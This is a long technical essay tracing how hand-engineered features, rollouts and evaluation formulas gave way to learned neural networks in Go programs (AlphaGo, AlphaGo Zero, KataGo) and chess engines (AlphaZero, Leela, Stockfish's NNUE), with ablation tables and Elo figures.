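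The 12-layer network predicted the human move in 55% of positions, about as often as a strong amateur who took the same test. Maddison and colleagues then had it play games without search, using the move it rated highest. It won 97% of games against GnuGo, an older program. Against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program, it won 47% when Pachi had 10,000 rollouts per move. With 100,000 rollouts, Pachi won 89%. According to the researchers, removing the ladder plane would not have changed these results much.

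Joining the network to a search was harder because the two ran at very different speeds. The search made about 47,000 rollouts a second, while the network took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, or fewer than 1,000 positions a second. The researchers let the search continue using its ordinary rules and added the network's recommendations to the tree whenever they arrived. With 100,000 rollouts per move, this hybrid beat the network alone in 87% of games.

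*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2016) describes Facebook's program Darkforest, which used only 25 input planes. Tian and Zhu dropped the inputs that require playing a move ahead, such as the number of stones it would capture. Their network, which was wider than the earlier one and trained to predict several moves at once, still predicted 57% of moves. Four of the 25 planes, which described a point's position and the nearby territory, made little difference. Larger networks were already reducing the need for hand-computed inputs before AlphaGo appeared.

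Ladders were an exception, because the network sometimes lost games by misjudging them. Tian and Zhu attributed this to the rarity of ladders in actual play and added a small hand-written search to handle them. They also kept Pachi's hand-written rules for the rollouts. A learned rollout policy predicted expert moves reasonably well for its speed, but the program played worse with it.

Darkforest made its search wait for the network at every new position. On the KGS Go server, where amateur dan ranks start at 1 and rise with strength, the network alone reached 3 dan and the hybrid reached 5 dan. This matched Crazy Stone and Zen, the best programs without deep networks, but Darkforest needed 44 graphics processors to do it. These first hybrids equalled the older method but did not clearly surpass it.

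### Inside AlphaGo

AlphaGo went much further. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, the first win by a program over a professional on the full board without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, published the design in 2016. Its policy network proposed moves and took 48 planes as input:

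| Input | Planes | What the planes encode |
|---|---|---|
| Stones | 3 | Own stones, opponent's stones, empty points |
| Constants | 2 | One plane of ones, one of zeros |
| Move history | 8 | How many turns ago each stone was played |
| Liberties | 8 | Number of liberties of each group |
| Liberties after a move | 8 | Number of liberties if the player moves here |
| Captures | 8 | How many opposing stones a move would capture |
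| Self-atari | 8 | How many of the player's own stones a move would expose to capture |
| Ladders | 2 | Whether a move here captures in a ladder, or escapes from one |
| Sensible moves | 1 | Whether a move is legal and does not fill the player's own eye |

An eye is an empty point that a player has surrounded, and a player who fills their own eyes can lose the group. Most feature types have eight planes because each number has its own plane. For liberties, one plane marks groups with one liberty, another marks groups with two, and so on up to eight or more.

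Hand-written code calculated 35 of these planes from the position. Most of that code uses only the rules of the game, and Silver and colleagues regard the ladder calculation as the one tactical feature. The ladder planes gave the network information that it could not always have computed itself. Its first layer used 5-by-5 filters and the next eleven used 3-by-3 filters, so each output could depend only on stones within 13 points in any direction, and a ladder can run farther than that.

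DeepMind trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from the games of strong amateurs. It then trained a copy through games against earlier versions of itself, adjusting the copy's weights to make it win more often. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games when neither used search. The original worked better inside the search, however, presumably because people play a greater variety of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on a single best one.

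The self-trained copy of the policy network also generated data for the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained the value network on human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because consecutive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. They therefore had the self-trained network play more than 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each.

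AlphaGo's rollouts needed a much faster policy than the policy network, which took 3 milliseconds to choose a move. The rollout policy took 2 microseconds. It compared the areas around the candidate move and the previous move with more than 100,000 small patterns, including about 8,000 for one way of killing a captured shape from inside. It also used a few common-sense rules, such as saving stones from capture. Each pattern had a weight fitted to human games. The policy matched the expert move only 24% of the time, but it could finish a whole game in about a millisecond.

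The search combined all these parts. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo chose the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. A move the network likes gets an early advantage, which shrinks as the search tries the move more often and Q becomes more reliable. When the search reached a new position, it evaluated the position in two ways and combined the answers:

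V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout, and λ was 0.5, so AlphaGo took a plain average of the two. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, if the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the position scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. Further visits to the same part of the tree add to the average, so one unlucky rollout matters less.

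| Part of AlphaGo | Type |
|---|---|
| 35 of the 48 input planes | Engineered |
| Policy network | Learned, mainly from human games |
| Value network | Learned, from games of self-play |
| Rollout policy | Engineered patterns with fitted weights |
| Temporary move probabilities, used until the policy network answers | Engineered patterns with fitted weights |
| Tree search and averaging rule | Engineered, but with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules |

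The networks had already replaced some hand-engineered methods. AlphaGo had no opening book. It also omitted several shortcuts that most Monte Carlo programs used to share information between similar moves, because these no longer helped once the policy network guided the search. Its rollouts contained less hand-made knowledge than those of the best earlier programs.

### AlphaGo without some of its parts

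Silver and colleagues trained policy networks of the same size on fewer input planes and played each against the standard version. For the last column, both sides used AlphaGo's full search.

| Inputs to the policy network | Moves predicted | Games won, networks alone | Games won, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones and one constant (4 planes) | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| The same and move history (12 planes) | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
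| The same and liberties (20 planes) | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| All 48 planes | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The main text of the paper gives a larger difference in accuracy, 57.0% with all features against 55.7% with only the board and history. Those two networks also differed in width, so 0.7 points is the fairer figure. Small differences in accuracy can still matter a good deal in play. Winning 34% of games corresponds to a deficit of about 115 Elo, and the liberty planes helped the program win more games without improving its accuracy. The researchers retrained the policy network for each set of inputs but left the value network unchanged, so the test gives little evidence of how much the features helped to judge positions.

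Removing whole components had much larger effects. In the next table, versions without the policy network used the temporary pattern-based probabilities throughout.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 |

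Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the tournament, had a rating of 1,929. AlphaGo's search without either network was rated well below that, so the networks account for its entire lead. Removing the rollouts weakened the full program by 713 points, while removing the value network weakened it by 474. AlphaGo in 2015 therefore depended on its engineered rollouts at least as much as on its learned judgement of positions. The gap between these two reduced versions may be smaller than the ratings imply, since the one with rollouts won only 61% of their direct games.

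The value network estimated how a game between strong players would end, while the rollouts gave the exact result of a game between weak ones. Their errors differed enough that averaging the two evaluations beat using either alone in at least 95% of games. A better value network might still have made the rollouts unnecessary.

Hardware also contributed to AlphaGo's lead. The version rated 2,890 had eight graphics processors and five seconds per move. With one graphics processor and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, still about 250 points above Crazy Stone.

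### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next published design, AlphaGo Zero, dropped nearly all the engineered parts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced the program. Its input has 17 planes. Eight show the current player's stones in the current and seven previous positions, eight show the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one shows whose turn it is. The program needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid certain repetitions, which it cannot recognise from the current stones alone. AlphaGo Zero uses no liberty counts, ladder planes, rollouts or human games. A single network produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win.

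Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself and searches before every move, guided by its current network. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so its results can serve as a lesson for the network. For each stored position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's estimate v with the actual result z. The second becomes smaller as the network's move probabilities p approach π, the proportions in which the search tried the moves. The third penalizes large weights (θ stands for all the weights). A better network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches produce better training targets. In AlphaGo the labels for the policy network came mostly from people, while in Zero the search produces them.

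AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it won all 100 games against that version. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Silver and colleagues list what Zero still took from people: the rules, a scoring method, a network laid out to match the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. Zero also kept the hand-written tree search. The final network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and search raised that to 5,185.

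### Fan, Lee, Master and Zero

The paper names the earlier versions after their opponents and gives ratings for all of them. AlphaGo Fan is the 2015 program, running on many machines. AlphaGo Lee had a similar design with larger networks, and its value network learned from games the whole program played against itself. TPUs are Google's chips for running neural networks.

| Program | Best-known result | Hardware | Elo | Gain |
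|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Leading program before AlphaGo | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | +1,215 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | +595 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | +1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | +327 |

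Master is the most informative of these about how much the engineered parts contributed. It had Zero's network architecture, training algorithm and tree search, but it kept the hand-made features and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee and began its training on human games. It seems safe to conclude that a program could reach the highest level yet seen without the features, rollouts or human games, and that most of the improvement from Lee to Zero, 1,119 points out of 1,446, came while all three were still in use.

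The comparison doesn't show how much of the last 327 points came from removing the features, because DeepMind removed the rollouts and the human games at the same time. The features could have helped Master while the human games hurt it, for example by steering it towards conventional play, and the total would look the same. Rollouts that had added 700 points to AlphaGo in 2015 might have wasted computing time once the value estimate was much better. The paper does not report how large Master's network was or how long it trained, while the Zero that beat it had a network twice as deep as in the first run and 40 days of training. To isolate the features' effect, DeepMind would have had to train two otherwise identical programs, one with 48 planes and one with 17, and it published no such test.

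The researchers published a separate test of the network architecture. They trained four networks on the same two million games of self-play and used each in AlphaGo Zero's search. Two had the 12 convolutional layers of AlphaGo Lee. The other two were residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. One version of each design used separate networks for moves and values, and the other combined them.

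Switching to residual networks raised the rating by over 600 points, but these networks were also more than three times as deep, so the gain doesn't come from the residual design alone. Combining the two tasks added about 600 more points. Silver and colleagues attribute this second gain partly to the saving in computation, but mainly to the network having to form a description of the board that serves both tasks.

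Together the two changes were worth about 1,200 rating points, close to the difference between Lee and Master. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because Master also had a new training algorithm and the test used data from a program that was already very strong. Still, it makes better networks a likely cause of much of the improvement from Lee to Master. In Go, as in speech recognition, the learned part improved a great deal after it was introduced and before the engineered parts were removed. The ratings need some caution, since related programs mostly played one another. DeepMind included the results of the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

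### KataGo and the return of hand-made inputs

Few others had the computing power to train as DeepMind did. Facebook's reproduction, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, and Leela Zero, an open-source project, relied on volunteers' computers for years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program designed to learn with less computation. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but it restores some of the inputs that DeepMind had removed.

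KataGo's network takes 18 planes and 10 numbers that describe the game as a whole. Besides the stones, recent moves and rules, they include:

- groups with one, two or three liberties;
- stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, now and in the two previous positions, and moves that start a successful one;
- areas that are safe even if the owner passes for the rest of the game, which an algorithm can prove;
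- whether komi and the size of the board together add up to an odd or even number, which affects close scores.

Wu also added training targets based on how Go is scored. Zero's network learns only who won, while KataGo's also predicts the final margin and which player will own each point of the board. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. The ownership map shows a large error in that corner and none elsewhere, so training can correct that part of the judgement. These predictions guide the learning, but the program in Wu's paper doesn't need them to choose a move.

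To measure the effect of each addition, Wu trained versions without it for about two days. The full program reached 1,329 Elo on the scale of that experiment. It reached 1,168 without the special inputs and two small shortcuts for ending games, and 1,139 without the ownership and score targets. To reach the same strength, the program needed about 1.55 times as much training without the inputs and 1.65 times as much without the targets. If the effects multiply, the two together reduced the training needed by a factor of about 2.6.

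KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, equivalent to 1.4 years on one graphics processor instead of 74 years. Most of that saving came from sources other than the inputs. In the same tests, four general techniques that could also help programs for other games gave a combined factor of about 3.6, and Wu attributes part of the remainder to differences in infrastructure. Wu suspects that the short tests understate the benefit of several techniques. The tests measure how fast the program learned, so they don't show whether a program without the inputs would eventually catch up. Zero's results suggest that a developer with enough computers can do without the inputs.

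The inputs also addressed weaknesses with large groups and ladders. Networks like Leela Zero's, which receive no liberty counts, can lose track of the liberties of a large, sprawling group because they have to gather the count from many distant points. Ladders cause trouble even when every group is small. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in its training. A search can read out a ladder move by move, but it has to do so again in every variation where the ladder appears, which takes time. In early experiments with KataGo, liberty inputs removed the blind spots about large groups, and ladder inputs nearly eliminated mistakes in ordinary ladders.

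The ladder inputs had a drawback. On rare occasions it is right to chase stones in a ladder that doesn't work, because the chase creates threats on the other side of the board. A program that is told the ladder fails spends less effort on the chase and is more likely to miss the exception. The inputs were still worthwhile because ordinary ladders are so much more common.

By June 2020, after a five-month run, KataGo had become significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best official networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's changes protect it from some known weaknesses of neural Go programs, but its main result is a way to beat KataGo by exploiting other weaknesses. One attack makes KataGo misjudge groups that form a closed ring. KataGo's developers responded with another kind of hand-made knowledge. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the main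 training run has included hand-written positions based on this attack since December 2022. A year later, researchers found a different attack that beat KataGo's strongest network in 91% of games, even when it searched 512 positions per move.

Since then, most of the project's announced changes have concerned the learned part. In April 2025, KataGo's developers began recording extra data that could help train a network to estimate the value of each possible move separately. In July 2026 they released versions based on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. These were stronger and more efficient than the convolutional versions, and in late August the developers began switching self-play to them. A transformer can relate distant points of the board directly, which might make ladders easier to learn. The project's update notes contain nothing about the ladder and liberty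 inputs, so it is unclear whether the new networks still benefit from them.

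## Chess and shogi: a neural evaluation inside a hand-written search

Chess programs were already far stronger than any person when neural networks reached the top level, so a learned component had less to add than in Go. In August 2020, a neural network took over the scoring of positions in Stockfish, the leading program. The developers removed the hand-written scoring formula three years later, and the program lost almost no strength. People still write the search that decides which positions to score. The network's design came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

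### Alpha-beta search

A chess program examines a tree of moves and replies, stops after a certain number of moves, and scores each position it has reached, with high scores favouring White. It then works backwards, taking the highest score among the available moves where White is to move and the lowest where Black is. This rule, called minimax, assumes that both players choose well.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as minimax but examines fewer positions. In an example from Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the program examines White's first move fully and finds that Black's best reply leaves a score of 10. It then finds a reply to White's second move that leaves 0. The second move can therefore score at most 0 for White, so White will prefer the first, and the program can skip Black's other replies to the second. Alpha is the best score White is sure of so far, and beta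 is the same for Black. In a test position where White could give checkmate, Klein's minimax program examined 46,828 positions and the alpha-beta version examined 9,050.

How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves. If it had tried White's weaker move first, it would not yet have had the score of 10 for comparison and could not have skipped anything. Programmers therefore write rules that put promising moves first, such as captures of valuable pieces or replies that worked well in similar positions.

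Other rules shorten the search further. In null-move pruning, the program checks what would happen if a player passed. If the player would still be doing very well, the position is probably too good for the opponent to allow, and the program stops searching it. This fails in the rare positions where every move does harm and passing would be best, so the program needs another rule to detect them. A "quiescence search" follows captures until the position is quiet. Without it, a program that stopped just after its queen took a knight would count the knight as won and miss the recapture of the queen.

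*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists more than a dozen such techniques in Stockfish 8, along with an opening book and a table of perfect play for endgames with few pieces. Many of the techniques contain knowledge of chess, whereas AlphaGo Zero's tree search used no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Klein recalls that one neat idea of this kind could once gain a program 50 or 100 Elo.

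### The hand-written evaluation

The score of a quiet position came from a weighted sum:

v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Each φ is a programmer-defined feature of the position s, and each w is its weight. Stockfish's features covered material, piece mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many smaller matters. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The score is measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In an invented example, White has an extra pawn (+100) and a pair of bishops (+30), but also a weak pawn (−15) and an exposed king (−60). The sum is +55, or about half a pawn in White's favour.

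Good features were hard to find because strong players often cannot explain their judgement. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with one of Shredder's moves, and the player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

Each new feature also makes the evaluation slower, so the program searches fewer positions. Fruit, an influential open-source program, beat many competitors with a rather simple evaluation because it could search deeper. Any replacement for the formula had to be accurate enough to make up for the searching time it used, and neural networks had not been.

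### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind avoided the problem by replacing the search as well. AlphaZero, presented in December 2017, applied AlphaGo Zero's network design, self-play training and Monte Carlo tree search to chess and shogi. It used none of Stockfish's techniques. For chess, the network takes 119 input planes, which encode the pieces in the current and seven previous positions and information needed to apply the rules, such as castling rights.

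Moving from Go to chess and shogi required few changes. The network had to predict an expected result instead of a chance of winning, because chess games are often drawn. Silver and colleagues also dropped the rotations and reflections that had multiplied the training data in Go, since pawns only move forward. Each of the three games still needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

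AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips. It passed Stockfish 8 after four hours. The fully trained versions then played 100 games against Stockfish and 100 against Elmo, the computer shogi champion, at one minute per move. The last row uses the Elo formula to convert each score into a rating difference.

| | Chess, against Stockfish 8 | Shogi, against Elmo |
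|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Opponent's positions per second | 70 million | 35 million |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 91% |
| Equivalent lead | about 100 Elo | about 400 Elo |

The lead in chess was modest beside the gaps between successive versions of AlphaGo, although the many draws compress it.

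AlphaZero's network was much too slow for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Klein gives the example of a network that needs a tenth of a second per position, so a chess program could evaluate only ten positions a second. Graphics chips are faster, but mainly when they process many positions together. Alpha-beta search works best when it evaluates one position at a time, because each score affects which positions the program can skip next.

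Silver and colleagues suggest that errors in the network's evaluations are a second obstacle. Suppose a player can reach ten equal positions, and the network scores nine of them 0 but mistakenly gives the tenth +3. Minimax picks the highest score and passes +3 up the tree. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores, so the error shrinks to +0.3 if it visits all ten positions equally often. Earlier attempts to put a neural network into alpha-beta search had fallen short. DeepChess, from 2016, reached the level of a strong grandmaster, far below the best programs.

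Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero improved more with extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did, which led them to question the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for these games. But AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in both search and evaluation, so neither this result nor the match showed which was responsible.

Volunteers rebuilt the design as the open-source program Leela Chess Zero. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes Leela as an end-to-end neural alternative to Stockfish. This is true only in the looser sense of "end-to-end", because Leela also relies on a tree search that people wrote. According to Klein, Leela needs one of the latest and best graphics cards to run at an acceptable speed. Most people's computers therefore still ran a hand-written evaluation in the first half of 2020.

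### NNUE, a network that is cheap to update

The solution came from Yu Nasu, a shogi programmer. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) proposed an "efficiently updatable neural network", abbreviated backwards as NNUE. The design relies on the fact that successive positions in a search differ by only one move.

Shogi programs already took advantage of this. Most of the strong ones gave a weight to every arrangement of a king and two other pieces on particular squares, and evaluated a position by adding up the weights of the arrangements it contained. After each move, the program subtracted the weights of the arrangements that had disappeared and added those of the new ones. Programmers had chosen this kind of feature, but machine learning had set the enormous number of weights. Shogi programs therefore relied on learning for more of their evaluation than chess programs did, even before neural networks became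 competitive.

In such a sum, an arrangement of pieces always counts for the same amount, so, as Nasu notes, the sum cannot directly represent that the arrangement is valuable in one situation and useless in another. A neural network can, and Nasu designed one that still let a program update the computationally intensive part by adding and subtracting.

Each input stands for a combination of three facts: the square of a player's own king, the type and owner of another piece, and the square of that piece. For example, the input for "own king on e1, own knight on b1" is 1 if both pieces are on those squares and 0 otherwise. With 64 king squares, 10 kinds of piece (five for each side, excluding kings) and 64 piece squares, there are 40,960 inputs. The network has one such set from White's point of view and another from Black's. At the start of a game, only 30 inputs in each set are 1, one for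 every piece other than the kings.

The first layer turns each set into 256 numbers, and three small layers turn these into a score. The first chess version had slightly more than 40,960 inputs, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an article on the Chessprogramming wiki. The extra inputs are there because of a leftover from shogi.

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, applied once for each player | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 |
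| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

More than 99.8% of the weights are in the first layer, where the program uses very few of them at each move. It recalculates the later layers completely every time, but they are small and their weights are 8-bit integers. An ordinary processor can multiply 32 pairs of such integers with one instruction. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that a shogi program would evaluate about as many positions per second as with the old sum.

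The inputs contain little beyond where the pieces stand, but Nasu chose to describe everything relative to the king. Klein thinks the idea comes from shogi, in which players build a fortress of pieces around their king. It also works in chess, though Klein thinks nobody has a satisfying explanation for why.

### One move through the network

Suppose the kings are on e1 and e8 and White moves a knight from b1 to c3. In White's set of inputs, "own king on e1, own knight on b1" changes from 1 to 0, and "own king on e1, own knight on c3" changes from 0 to 1. Everything else in the set stays the same. Each input has 256 weights, one for each output of the first layer, and the program has kept the sum of the weights of all active inputs. It now calculates

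new sum = old sum − weights(king e1, knight b1) + weights(king e1, knight c3)

With invented values for three of the 256 numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sum | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Subtract: knight on b1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Add: knight on c3 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| New sum | 0.50 | −0.35 | 1.05 |
| After clipping | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

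The last step, clipping, replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This makes the network more flexible than a weighted sum, because the value of a piece now depends on where the others stand. Once the third number has reached 1, for instance, another piece that would push it higher has no effect. The program keeps the unclipped sum for the next update.

The program does the same for Black's set, where the two inputs are "own king on e8, enemy knight on b1" and "own king on e8, enemy knight on c3". It then joins the two groups of 256 numbers, starting with the group for the player whose turn it is, and passes them through the small layers.

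The update takes 512 additions and subtractions for each set. With all the pieces on the board, adding up the 30 active inputs from scratch would take 7,680. A capture takes another 256 subtractions per set to remove the captured piece. A king move takes more work, because every input in that player's set depends on the king's square, so the program has to rebuild that player's whole sum. Kings move rarely until the endgame, so these rebuilds add little work overall.

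### From shogi to Stockfish

Nasu's paper was available only in Japanese, and Klein says the chess world largely overlooked it, partly because nobody knew whether the idea would work outside shogi. Stockfish linked the two communities because the shogi program YaneuraOu, which adopted NNUE, had borrowed from its search code. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, another shogi programmer, put NNUE into Stockfish 10, partly to give something back. Volunteers began training and testing chess networks in earnest in the summer of 2020. In principle, part of that year's jump in chess could have come as early as 2018.

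The first chess networks learned from Stockfish's own scores, but they could become better than the evaluation formula behind those scores because the scores came from a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate immediately what the old formula would have found only by looking several moves ahead. *Chess AI* (2021) compares this to multiplying the depth of the search.

Stockfish's later networks learned partly from evaluations by Leela, a program with less hand-engineering. For version 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions that Leela had evaluated with billions of their own. For version 18, they could train on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and for version 19 they used a strong Leela network to score hundreds of billions. The old formula thus lost its role as a source of training labels too. Leela's network is too large to run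 inside Stockfish's search, but it can score positions ahead of time, and a smaller network can learn from those scores.

### The gain at entry

Stockfish's developers test changes by playing tens of thousands of games between two versions on volunteers' computers. In August 2020 they compared the network with the handcrafted evaluation inside the same program. In the first test, each side had 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. In the second, both had twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one. Stockfish's announcement gives the results:

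| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Wins for the network | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Losses | 8,543 | 2,677 |
| Draws | 27,264 | 24,567 |
| Elo gain | 92.8 | 89.5 |

The network won 2.8 games for every loss in the first test and 4.8 in the second, which used more time and processing power. The gain looks slightly smaller in the second test because 61% of its games were draws, compared with 45% in the first.

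These tests are close to a clean ablation, since the search stayed the same and only the evaluation changed. They partly answer the question AlphaZero's match had left open by showing that alpha-beta search could use a neural evaluation very well. The errors that worried Silver and colleagues did not cancel the benefit. The comparison may understate that benefit, because developers had spent years tuning the search to the old evaluation.

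The gain came despite a large loss of speed. On Klein's computer, Stockfish 11 searched about 7.5 million positions a second and Stockfish 12 about 4.6 million. Klein also tested several versions on an endgame from one of AlphaZero's wins, in which White was a pawn down. Stockfish 8 evaluated it as equal. Stockfish 11 gave White an advantage of 0.25 pawns and Stockfish 12 one of 1.04, much closer to the game's result. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a report on a major tournament for chess programs, noted that the version with the network also defended better than the classical one. This surprised the reviewer, because self-learning programs are not known for defence.

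The patch that left lopsided positions to the old formula, which was less accurate but faster, added about another 20 Elo. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, it made the program up to 10% faster. The developers kept changing which positions went to each evaluation. A change in September 2020, recorded in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200908-2056* (2020), gave the old formula a one-in-eight chance of scoring positions with even a moderate imbalance. Another sent more lopsided positions to the network when the player ahead was making no progress. NextChessMove's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* explains that the old formula might be overrating a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. The developers therefore wrote new rules to combine the two evaluations, and had to maintain them as the network improved.

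Stockfish 12 came out on 2 September 2020. In the project's own comparison shortly before the release, the new version was 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11 over 49,862 games, according to *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, a forum thread by Steppenwolf and others. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reports that tests by Chess.com gave similar results. The gain also reflects eight months of other work, and Stockfish's developers credit it to both the network and adjustments throughout the program.

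### The jump in years of prior trend

Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 was 50 Elo stronger than version 10 and 150 Elo stronger than version 8, which had lost to AlphaZero. Dividing each gain by the time between the two releases gives a yearly rate.

| Earlier trend | Gain | Period | Elo per year | Years needed for 130 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 to 11 | 50 | November 2018 to January 2020 | 44 | 3.0 |
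| Stockfish 8 to 11 | 150 | November 2016 to January 2020 | 47 | 2.8 |

About seven and a half months passed between versions 11 and 12. Subtracting those months, as AI Impacts does, puts the jump a little over two years ahead of the trend. The result is nearly the same for the network alone, which added 92.8 Elo in a single code change, equal to 2.1 years of progress at the first rate.

The result is approximate because the developers rounded the 50 and 150, and each rate is based on only two releases. The estimates also come from matches between versions of the same program, which often show larger differences than matches against a range of opponents. Draws add to the uncertainty. Using the ratio of wins to losses might make the jump look larger, but that would require win-loss ratios for the earlier releases too.

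Progress after the jump was about as fast as before it. Stockfish's developers measured gains of 36 Elo from version 14 to 15 and up to 50 from 15 to 16, over two years. They measured up to 46 from version 17 to 18 and up to 44 from 18 to 19, also over two years. That is 43 to 45 Elo a year. The choice of openings and the number of draws also affect these figures, so the underlying rate may have changed without showing up in the ratings. Still, chess looks different from speech recognition and Go, where the learned part brought larger gains in the years after it was added than when it was first added. *PAWN* (2026) puts the original Stockfish at 2747 Elo and Stockfish 18 at 3692. The 130 points gained with version 12 are about a seventh of that improvement.

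AI Impacts' rating series gives a longer baseline, though it ends in 2018. Stockfish's jump would have fallen short of the ten-year threshold, as did every jump in the series. The closest comparison is a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier trend, which AI Impacts links both to faster test computers and to a new version of the program Rybka. The average program on the list gained 120 points at about that time. Other rating lists showed a large jump without a change of hardware, so Rybka accounts for part of the increase. Measured in years of trend, a new computer and a better conventional program thus moved the Swedish record further than the neural network seems to have moved Stockfish.

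The two measurements are not strictly comparable. AI Impacts looked at the best program at the end of each year, playing long games against many others. The Swedish testers continued their work and published *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* a few months after Stockfish 12 appeared, so someone could extend the series and check. AlphaZero was unlikely to appear in the list, because the testers use programs that people can run on the list's standard computers.

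### Removing the old evaluation

The developers removed the handcrafted evaluation from the development version on 11 July 2023, the date that Soszynski, in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, gives. By then the program used it only when one side's advantage in material had nearly decided the game. Three tests of 100,000 games each measured the effect:

| | Wins without the old evaluation | Losses | Elo change |
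|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 24,916 | 25,592 | −2.35 |
| Second test | 25,010 | 25,512 | −1.74 |
| Third test | 25,673 | 26,162 | −1.70 |

The two-Elo loss is small but real, since the margin of error was about one point. At the rate of improvement before the network was added, it equals two to three weeks of progress, while the gain from adding the network equals about two years.

The developers accepted the loss because the old evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. They give their reasons in the note that accompanied the change, copied in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*. They had kept the formula unchanged since Stockfish 12, hoping to find ideas in its code for new network inputs or search improvements, but this "did not materialize". They thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind, but it no longer mattered for the program's strength, and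 they expected even the two-point loss to shrink in longer games.

Some users wanted to keep the handcrafted evaluation anyway. In the same forum thread, syzygy and amchess (2023) debated its value for explaining play, which a playing-strength test cannot measure. amchess argued that the old terms corresponded to ideas that chess teachers use, such as the positional principles of the nineteenth-century champion Wilhelm Steinitz, and that the program could have kept the formula as an option. syzygy argued that handcrafted evaluations had never played like people in any case.

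The developers also hoped that removing the old formula would encourage someone to build a faster, less accurate network for one-sided positions. Within months, Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, had a second, smaller network that took over the formula's job of quickly scoring positions with an obvious winner. The developers retired this network in version 19 because it did badly in some positions, leaving the job to the main network.

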